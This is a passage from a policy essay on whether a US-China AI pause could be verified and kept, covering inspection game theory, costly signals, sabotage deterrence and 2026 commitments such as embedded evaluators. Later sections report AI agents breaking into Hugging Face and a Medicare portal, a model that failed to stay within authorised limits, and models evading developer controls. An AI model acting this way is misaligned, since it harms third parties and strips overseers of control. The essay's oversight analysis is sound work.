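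After finding the programme, the government still has to act. Gan cites a 1989 American government assessment, written for talks on cutting nuclear arms, that distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. If the leader needs two months to restart its own development, the response window in month 24 is less than four months.

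### What would deter a cheat?

Gan gives both governments the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4. They expect to share control equally unless one breaks away. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

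Keeping the pause is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each government. A race is worth 1.0 to each, and a breakout that the rival never answers is worth 3.2 to the government that breaks out. A government that waits while its rival breaks out gets 0.6, so it would restart if it learned of the breakout in time, and both would then get 1.0 from racing.

If inspectors catch cheating in time with probability q, cheating is worth q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2. This falls to 2.5, the value of keeping to the pause, when q is about 32 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would miss it two times in three, because a cheat loses more if caught than it gains if missed.

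A 32 per cent chance of detection within a 12-month response window requires a detection rate of only 0.032 a month. In general, the monthly rate must be at least 0.383 divided by the window in months, so a shorter window requires a higher rate. Inspection must also be worth its cost. In Gan's example, inspection costs each government 27 times the detection rate, and each values the pause at 1.5 more than a race. Neither will therefore pay for a rate above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 a month.

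| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Chance of detection in time at a rate of 0.2 | Rate needed to deter | Value of the pause after paying for that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 91% | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 87% | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 82% | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 76% | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 68% | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months, the required rate reaches the maximum the governments are willing to pay for. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but cooperation fails because the pause would be worth less than the 1.0 each government expects from a race, so both refuse to pay for it.

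Deterrence with a 32 per cent chance of detection also depends on the rival weighing the odds as Gan does. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent, inspectors would need a detection rate of 0.19 a month from the start, six times the rate that deterrence requires. At Gan's price, this would cost 5.2, over three times what each government gains from the pause.

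### Buying more time

Gan's model shows how sensitive the date is to the terms of the agreement and to how similar the rivals are.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, under inspection | 25.5 |
| Inspection at half the price | 31.8 |
| Inspection at twice the price | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
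| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Copying supplies 41 per cent of the follower's progress | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

With half-price inspection, the calculation ends at 31.8 months. The pause is due to last 36 months, so by then a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

If safety research is matched, the follower does as much of it as the leader for as long as both keep the pause. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 per cent chance of catastrophe used in the payoffs, which lowers it to 6.8 per cent. Keeping the pause is then worth more, so governments are less tempted to cheat and more willing to pay for inspection. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research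 raises the price of inspection by more than about 27 per cent.

A follower that relies less on copying catches up sooner, because its own research doesn't slow down as the gap closes. With the leader's computing power, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even from six months behind. At Gan's baseline price for inspection, the two could never agree on a pause. At half that price they could, because the window would then need to be only 3.45 months. This makes cheap inspection most valuable between close rivals. It also suggests that a leader can't use the gap in benchmark scores alone to judge how safe a pause would be.

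Growth in computing power shortens the follower's catch-up time, so governments could also agree to stop that growth, perhaps by halting chip production. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would then stay at 12 months. Better algorithms could still shorten it, so governments would also have to limit research, as MIRI's draft treaty does. Gan suggests other remedies, including a detection standard that tightens over time and an earlier scheduled restart.

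Plan A's pause would last five years, much longer than the agreement lasts in any case in the table. Planning a longer pause doesn't by itself help. When Gan assumes slower AI progress and extends the planned pause to six years, the agreement still fails in month 19, or in month 28 with matched safety research. Plan A's open research might also help the follower catch up, which would make the agreement fail even sooner. The comparison is loose, however, because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, an earlier stage than Plan A's.

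### How far can we trust the dates?

Gan chose the payoffs and the price of inspection for illustration and calls the dates conditional boundaries rather than estimates of how long a treaty would last. The shrinking of the window is more robust than these dates. In every variation that gives the leader some time to respond, the window is shorter in month 24 than at the start.

Timing matters only if a temporary lead is worth having. Suppose the follower breaks the pause on the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Once the leader restarts, it still finishes first. A follower that cared only about finishing first would therefore gain little from cheating. To gain more, it would have to use its temporary lead, for example to carry out an attack or make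 a threat.

Extreme danger can also weaken deterrence. The example assumes a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race, but Gan's own simulation uses 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, restarting would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 to the leader, while waiting would be worth at least 0, even if it were just as dangerous. The leader would therefore let the follower go ahead, and a follower that knew this would have no reason to fear inspectors. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the leader's threat to restart to be believable. The pause then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

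If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, the threat to restart is believable from the first day. But the pause is worth less to both governments, and at the baseline price they abandon it almost immediately. At half that price, it lasts until month 5.3.

The safety benefit of a pause depends on what happens afterwards. In the simulation, a 24-month pause that both sides keep lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country to finish its programme can end the danger from the other. If both countries go on to finish their programmes, the pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 79 per cent.

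The price of inspection covers only resources, not the secrets that inspectors might expose. If counting those secrets raised the price from 27 to more than 47, the pause could not begin. The model also assumes that every report of cheating is true and public. In practice, a false alarm could restart the race, and a government might be unable to publish its evidence of real cheating. In Gan's model, each government starts the pause knowing how capable the other's AI is, unlike the states in some of the races that Emery-Xu and colleagues study.

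Even when all of Gan's conditions hold, racing remains an equilibrium. A government that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too, whether or not inspectors would catch it. Two governments could therefore sign the agreement, pay for the inspectors and still race.

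## What if the lead is known and is itself the threat?

Suppose trusted tests show that the United States is well ahead of China in AI. China may now expect the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If that happened, nobody could hold the United States to its earlier promises. Like the declining side in Powell's two-period example, China may prefer to act while it still can. It could race harder, sabotage American projects or attack them.

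In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest model a rival that must decide whether to attack before the leader gains its advantage. Suppose each side would lose 20 units in a war, and the rival would lose 100 if the leader came to dominate it. The rival does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 per cent.

China might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one to threaten China's survival. If China gives each of these an even chance, the chance that all three are true is 12.5 per cent. If tests then prove that the United States is on track, that chance doubles to 25 per cent. In this example, an attack is worthwhile at 25 per cent but not at 12.5 per cent, so learning who leads causes the war.

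Sabotage is worthwhile at a much lower chance of domination. If a cyberattack meant a loss of only 2 for China and had an even chance of stopping the American project, China would benefit from attacking whenever the chance of domination was above 4 per cent.

China may not want to attack, though. Karl Mueller, a defence analyst who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests it might let the United States get to AGI first, copy the results and try to use them better. Sabotage would then destroy what China hoped to copy.

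### Promises that a dominant state would keep

The United States would have to reduce China's fear, but not remove it. In the example, the chance that the United States would use its advantage would only have to fall from 50 per cent to below 40 per cent to bring the combined chance back under 20 per cent. If China expected to catch up eventually, the reassurance would only have to last until then. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal that might provide this reassurance.

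| Signal | When the leader pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise to respect other states' sovereignty, written into the rules that AI models follow |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A research programme to make models obey those rules |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying for that research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Chips placed in a country that could seize them |

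Suppose domination is worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and China can't tell which it faces. An American promise not to dominate would reassure China only if the penalty for breaking it were at least 50. Public opinion may not impose a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary if the country seemed to gain, and a dominant United States might no longer care what other governments thought.

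Congress could add to the penalty by insisting on a say before any attack, but the wording would need care. A 2014 bill required consultation for combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A quick attack by autonomous weapons might meet neither condition.

Sunk and installment costs fail as signals of restraint for a different reason. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would also gain 50 from domination later. An aggressive government would therefore pay any price that a restrained one would, so China learns nothing when the United States pays. Research on making models obey rules is an especially weak signal, because developers want obedient models anyway.

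Holding chips abroad creates a material penalty for attacking that doesn't depend on public opinion. The United States could leave its chips in another country indefinitely and use them over the internet, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its rival. But to deter an aggressive government, the chips would have to be worth at least 50 to it. That government might also take the chips back by force, although it would then have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

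Patell and Guest name two obstacles that affect all these signals. The power shift problem is that AI changes how much a penalty matters. A stock of chips very valuable today might be trivial to a country whose economy had since grown enormously. The type shift problem is that intentions may change, because new leaders take office or power tempts the current ones. In the example, China would attack if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance that a restrained government would turn aggressive and use its advantage.

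A large enough penalty would reduce the type shift problem, because it would deter even an aggressive government. A change of leaders is dangerous mainly when the penalty is too small to deter the government that eventually has the advantage. But the power shift problem makes it hard to know in advance how large the penalty must be.

### Taking domination off the table

The United States could instead try to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build only AI models that can't design decisive weapons or that always refuse to. Developers don't yet know how to make models refuse reliably, and China would also need proof that no hidden model existed. A model that passed every check might still help scientists invent something that others could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits.

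Another option is to limit how the weapons can be used. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. The United States would have to convert most of its arsenal to these weapons and prove that it wasn't building unrestricted replacements. An American government might also fake an attack to unlock the shield, or an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A simpler version would disable a missile if it entered a particular country's airspace, because it is easier to detect a missile's location than to determine who started a war.

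The United States could also set up an automatic penalty for itself, such as a switch that cut power to its military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a partly automatic penalty. If a member reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A data-centre switch would act faster, but a false alarm could disarm a country that had not attacked.

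Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such schemes today. They think restraint is hard to prove to a rival that is certain of both American dominance and American hostility, but easier to prove when the rival has doubts. Some of their milder measures could also backfire. For example, new rules for secret AI weapons might lead a rival to expect such weapons soon.

### Trading discoveries for restraint

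Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, look for a pact that the leader would still want to keep later. Two states do research that brings everyday benefits and may eventually produce transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Research by either state can also cause accidents that harm both. In the pact, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard restarts its research, the pact ends and both go back to racing.

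The pact keeps the gap between leader and laggard constant, so the laggard stays close enough to threaten to race again. That threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing its technology. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

In one of the paper's examples, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, and one discovery in ten brings transformative AI. After that, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. If the laggard is two discoveries behind, both keep the pact. If it is only one behind, it would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing, because it will probably win anyway.

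Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when everyday AI is valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching unless there were a deal. If everyday AI is worth less than that, a distant laggard may stop on its own. If it is worth too much, no deal is possible, whatever the size of the gap.

Higher stakes can make the pact easier to keep. If the harm from losing were only 1 per period instead of 4, the pact in the example would fail at every gap, because the leader would have too little to fear from a race. But the model measures gaps in discoveries, so we can't use it to judge whether China's seven-month lag is the right size for a pact to hold.

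The pact can sometimes hold without inspectors. A laggard may be tempted to do research in secret because it would still receive the leader's older discoveries. But an accident could expose it, and it would have to pay for research that might not produce transformative AI for many years. For some parameter values in the model, these deterrents are enough to make the laggard comply. In other cases, the leader expects cheating and refuses to share.

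Stafford and Trager compare their pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, and some were close enough to building a bomb that the superpowers took them seriously, so the final treaty promised to share peaceful technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. It is uncertain how much the bargain contributed to this. American alliances also discouraged countries from building bombs, and some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

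The pact guarantees that the leader will get transformative AI first, which is a serious weakness when the laggard fears domination. The model assumes that the harm from losing is fixed and that the laggard's only alternative to the pact is to race. A laggard that could also sabotage or attack might reject the pact. The model also assumes that every discovery is equally likely to be the decisive one, so neither side can tell when the race is about to end. If both could, the laggard might leave the pact for the kind of final sprint that Tan expects.

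### Sharing the prize

A leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single payment fails unless someone can enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments last longer, but the gap grows while the laggard does no research. Suppose the laggard would give up the race unpaid once it was five discoveries behind. The leader would stop paying at that point. The laggard foresees this and goes back to racing at a gap of four, while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that and stops paying at a gap of three, and so on until there is no deal.

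Stafford and Trager find that payments unravel in this way when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. When discoveries are rare, the payments can last long enough to satisfy the laggard. A pact to share wealth sometimes works when a pact to share technology would not.

The leader might instead let the laggard use its AI without revealing how it works. The laggard would benefit at once, but the leader could cut off access at any time. Mueller expects rewards to work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well. He suggests joint AI development by American and Chinese companies as one possibility.

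Tan proposes promising the loser a share of the winnings. This has the same problem, but worse, because the loser would collect only after the winner had become dominant. The promise would be easier to believe if the winner had already put something of similar value outside its control, such as the chips in Patell and Guest's scheme.

### Threatening to disable the leader's AI

Rivals can deter a leader without relying on its promises. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang predict that states will disable any rival project that threatens to dominate them. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state has reason to disable the project whether it expects the rival to control a superintelligence or to lose control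 of it. If every state knows this, all of them should be deterred from trying to build one.

The attacks could begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and end with missiles aimed at data centres. Barnett and Scher add that a state might corrupt a rival's model or attack its supply of chips. They think this situation may arise by default, because states that can easily sabotage each other's AI may do so without announcing any policy. The threat of attack alone might also persuade states to hold back.

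MAIM avoids the commitment problem because the laggard relies on what it can do now rather than on the leader's promises. But the laggard has to know when the leader is getting close, and Mueller expects progress towards AGI to be hard for outsiders to monitor precisely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is about to build superintelligence, and that spies would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of such cases but also in 20 per cent of cases where the rival was nowhere near. An alarm would be right only about 31 per cent of the time, so a state that struck at every alarm would usually hit a project that posed no immediate threat, and it would still miss one real threat in five.

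Inspectors could reduce both kinds of error, but a government that expected sabotage would be especially reluctant to let them in.

A clear threshold for attack might reduce misunderstandings, but a rival could then safely go right up to it. A vague one might make the rival more cautious, but could also lead it to cross the threshold by mistake.

*Against racing to AGI* supports deterrence over racing but warns that if projects become hard to sabotage, states would have only missiles to threaten each other with. A missile strike on a data centre could lead to nuclear war. Even successful sabotage may only delay a project. The American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, which came to light in 2010, set the programme back but didn't end it.

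The threat is also less mutual than its name suggests. A few nuclear warheads can devastate any country, but limited attacks might not cripple American AI, which is spread across many companies and sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* raises the idea of keeping American AI facilities vulnerable to reassure rivals. Mueller doubts that this would be easy, partly because private companies own most of the facilities. A laggard also has less to lose from an exchange of sabotage, so it might consider itself better off if each side destroyed the other's best data centres.

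### Would AI end nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI couldn't give a country a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, a known lead is much less of a threat. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army, so even a country that grew very rich through AI couldn't safely conquer it.

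To escape this, the leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same time, using thousands of machines in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is only about 13 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent, the chance that at least one survives is almost one in five.

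A perfect missile defence would have to cope with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably. Even then, the rival could smuggle bombs into the country or send them by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop. The rival could also protect its weapons from cyberattack by isolating their control systems more thoroughly from other networks.

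Fearon concedes that he can't answer someone who imagines an AI with unlimited powers, such as the power to control the minds of a country's leaders. But he thinks such an AI would be too dangerous to entrust to any government, so it would make little sense to race for one.

If China accepted Fearon's argument, it might put the chance that AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage at 10 per cent instead of 50. Even if China were sure that the United States led, and saw a 50 per cent chance that the United States would use such an advantage, the chance of domination would be only 5 per cent. War would no longer be worthwhile, but the cyberattack in the earlier example would still be worthwhile, though only barely.

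Some dangers would remain. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan, and that states might take risky steps to protect their nuclear forces. He also expects AI to make it easier for small groups to build biological weapons. He doesn't take a position on AI systems that act against human wishes, so his argument weakens only one of the two reasons for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* and leaves the other, the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI.

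### When a false belief is enough

Even if Fearon is right, governments may not believe him. Mueller stresses that a decision to attack depends on what leaders expect AI to do, correctly or not. A government could attack an AI project because it feared a disarming strike that no AI could carry out, much as the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that Iraq had already suspended.

AI companies may encourage such fears, because grand claims about AGI attract investors. Mueller advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, but recognises that the US government has much less influence on these beliefs than the companies do.

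Tests could more easily correct a false belief about who is ahead than one about what a future AI could do, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. The laggard can reassure itself more by making its nuclear forces harder to find and destroy, which doesn't require trusting the leader.

Mueller groups the leader's options into three approaches. Protecting data centres makes an attack less likely to succeed. In the earlier example, if a war that cost China 20 had only an even chance of stopping the American project, it would be worth fighting only if the chance of domination was above 40 per cent, twice the original threshold. Threatening to retaliate raises the cost of attacking, and reassurance makes the rival think domination is less likely. But the approaches can conflict. A leader can't fully protect its data centres while leaving them exposed to reassure its rival, and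 the forces it would need for retaliation could make the rival feel less safe.

Mueller doesn't expect AI to make deterrence fail in general. Leaders usually avoid wars they know will be very damaging, as a war between the United States and China would be. He is more concerned about small attacks that a government thinks it can hide. The threat of retaliation does little to stop an attacker that doesn't expect to be identified. If it is identified, a minor act of sabotage could grow into the war both sides wanted to avoid.

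## Do the commitments made so far let rivals check one another?

A government that finds a rival's AI agents in its computers may not know whether it is looking at an accident or an attack. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about such incidents. That month, the leading American AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators. Some companies had also paused their work or changed their rules about when they would pause.

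None of these commitments gives one rival the right to inspect another. The table compares them with two sets of laws that let a regulator inspect a company.

| Commitment | Who sees what | What a rival learns | After a breach | Does it show who leads or bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | Each government sees what the other sends | The content of any warning | No announced penalty | Shows a lead only by accident; limits nobody's AI |
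| US–China understanding on military AI | Only each country's own officials | Nothing it can check | No announced penalty | Shows nothing; a political promise |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | A METR team has access like an employee's | What METR publishes | Bad publicity | Not designed to rank companies; Anthropic bound itself |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Four groups see what their agreements allow | What the groups may publish | Bad publicity, perhaps a contract dispute | Not designed to rank companies; narrower than the original pledge |
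| White House accord | Outside auditors or evaluators | Nothing, unless someone publishes it | No penalty | Neither |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody inspects anything | Who signed | Nothing to breach | Neither |
| Company pauses | The company's own staff | The announcement | The company can restart when it likes | Gives hints; binds nobody |
| EU law | The European Commission can demand documents and test models | Little, because the Commission must protect secrets | Fines, or removal from the EU market | Doesn't rank companies; binds those selling in the EU |
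| Chinese law | Chinese regulators can question companies | Nothing, unless Beijing shares it | Penalties under Chinese law | Doesn't rank companies; binds those serving the Chinese public |

### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Five days later, the White House announced the alert system and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

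The channel could help when an accident looks like an attack. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

The timing of a warning matters a great deal. Suppose half of such intrusions are deliberate. Suppose also that a government whose agents have escaped by accident warns its rival before the rival notices 60 per cent of the time, while an attacker does so, as a cover story, only 5 per cent of the time. The rival can then put the chance of an attack at about 8 per cent if it receives an early warning, and at about 70 per cent if it finds the agents without one. A call after that point does little good, because an attacker would also say it was an accident.

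But an early warning can reveal how capable a model is. If a government reports that an unreleased model escaped and broke into a power company, its rival also learns what the model can do. A government that wants to hide a strong model therefore has a reason not to report the incident.

The other side can't easily tell when a warning is missing. If a model evades its developer's controls but never leaves the developer's network, there is no foreign victim to notice the incident. Only a spy or a whistleblower could then reveal that a warning was due.

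### What came out of Shenzhen

The two governments left the details for November, someone on the Chinese negotiating side told 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* called for the two sides to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do about a failure to report. Agreement on the last point would have been a partial step towards enforcement. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

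Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when they would start or how they would apply. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

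The leaders therefore announced nothing that either could check. Officials were due to hold their own round of talks later, on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still treated pre-release requirements for developers as a subject for future talks.

Bessent described the military understanding in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI shouldn't act alone in "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for a person would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would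 monitor compliance.

Monitoring would be hard even with clear definitions. A missile launch looks the same from outside whether an officer or a program ordered it, so inspectors would have to watch another country's chain of command. Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse that kind of access. Both governments might keep to the understanding anyway, because neither may want to hand such decisions to a machine. But each learns very little about the other from a promise that both would have kept without an agreement, and the promise would be hardest to keep in a war where waiting for a person to decide meant losing.

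Exchanging testing methods would be more useful for checking one another. If both governments ran the same tests, they could at least mean the same thing when they called a model dangerous. To believe each other's results, they would still need the kind of confidential test described earlier.

### The same ministry writes the chip rules

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. So the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue for the United States, also works to keep China behind. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the restrictions as a test of the two countries' fragile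 détente, and China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures.

The restrictions don't breach the September agreement, but they show how little of the competition it covers. Nothing in it slows the kind of shift in power that, in Powell's account, makes a bargain break down.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve these talks. If Chan is right, a trusted test that showed a narrow gap could weaken American support for the talks. Chan also thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

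Trump's statements on AI regulation are also mixed. On the day he met Xi, he told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The next day he announced the joint guardrails. A Chinese official would have to see the guardrails to know how much the announcement meant.

### Evaluators with a staff pass

Amodei proposed in September that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, with nearly the same access as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match him.

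Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why a test of the finished model isn't enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some dangers depend on how the company monitors the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo argues that a test just before release couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of testing itself, so it would benefit if companies accepted the argument.

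Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic considers information about its computing power and training commercially sensitive and will not make all of it public. A competitor can therefore learn whether METR considers Anthropic's work dangerous, and perhaps something about what Anthropic's models can do, but not how Anthropic divides its chips between customers and research.

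The team is also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs puts it at six people and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable. Six people could check a larger body of records by sampling at random, as inspectors would with chips, but they would need to know that Anthropic had shown them the full list.

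OpenAI has matched the pledge only in part. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord, which is a weaker commitment. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access. If it doesn't, OpenAI will have delivered less than Altman promised and faced only criticism for it.

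METR now works with both companies, so with enough access to each, it could form a view of which was ahead without either revealing its secrets to the other. But it has no permission to announce a ranking, and a company that feared one would have good reason to restrict what METR could see.

The evaluators could instead answer narrower questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly whether they hold. The proposal addresses the danger that AI models could secretly work against their developers, but rivals could use the same format. An evaluator could confirm that a company had started no training run above an agreed size, without describing how the company trains its models.

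A rival would believe such a report only if it thought the evaluator was free to publish bad news. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess. But Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) finds no settled answer to who should pay evaluators, how much they may see or whom they should report to. A favourable report is weaker evidence when the company can end the evaluator's access.

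Staff also have to feel free to talk to the evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That fear would weaken any inspection that depends on interviews, even if the company never intended to cause it.

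The six companies that signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A company could meet this pledge with a narrow audit and keep the results private. No Chinese company has signed the accord.

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which computer scientists call for tools to slow AI development, contains no promise from any company. If the government paid for such tools, inspectors might one day use them, but a rival reading the letter learns only how many experts are worried.

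### What a rival can read into a pause

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Rivals could check this change by reading the policy. They learned that the earlier pledge had bound Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wanted it to. The new version may be easier to believe, because a company that is well ahead gives up less by stopping. It also makes restraint depend on who leads, and Anthropic has to judge that without seeing its competitors' unreleased models. If Anthropic paused under this rule, its competitors could infer that it thought it was far ahead.

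OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it announced a broader pause that covered training and the use of tools by its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

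These moves delayed OpenAI and probably lost it sales, so they are better evidence of caution than a speech. Competitors could see that the new model hadn't appeared, but they couldn't confirm why. A company whose model was disappointing or too expensive to run might also withhold it, and would rather give safety as the reason.

A training pause is harder to check than a missing release, because the chips can keep running on other work. Fudenberg and Koh show that a company has good reason to stop if it can see that its rival has stopped. OpenAI's competitors had only its announcement, and OpenAI alone would decide when to restart. Evaluators inside the company could have confirmed the pauses, but OpenAI didn't sign its agreements until November.

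OpenAI has since released data on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz calls an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Such a record can show how quickly a company is improving. A rival could compare OpenAI's record with its own only if both companies had measured the same text in the same way, and the rival would still have to trust OpenAI's figures unless an evaluator had checked them.

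### Three months to report a break-in

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't report this to the Australian government until September.

Voluntary disclosure went badly here even though the conditions were fairly easy. Australia is a US ally, and the breach affected a real government system, so there was an outside victim to inform. A report to a rival would face more obstacles because the US–China channel connects governments. An American company would have to tell Washington, which would then have to decide whether to tell Beijing.

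Part of such a delay may occur because the company hasn't yet noticed the break-in. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident wouldn't shorten that part. The company would also need to keep good logs of what its agents do and search them promptly.

A warning that took three months would use up a quarter of the leader's response window at the start of the pause in Gan's example, and more than half of it two years later. The comparison is loose because accidents differ from secret training programmes, but a company or government has much more reason to hide a secret programme than an accident.

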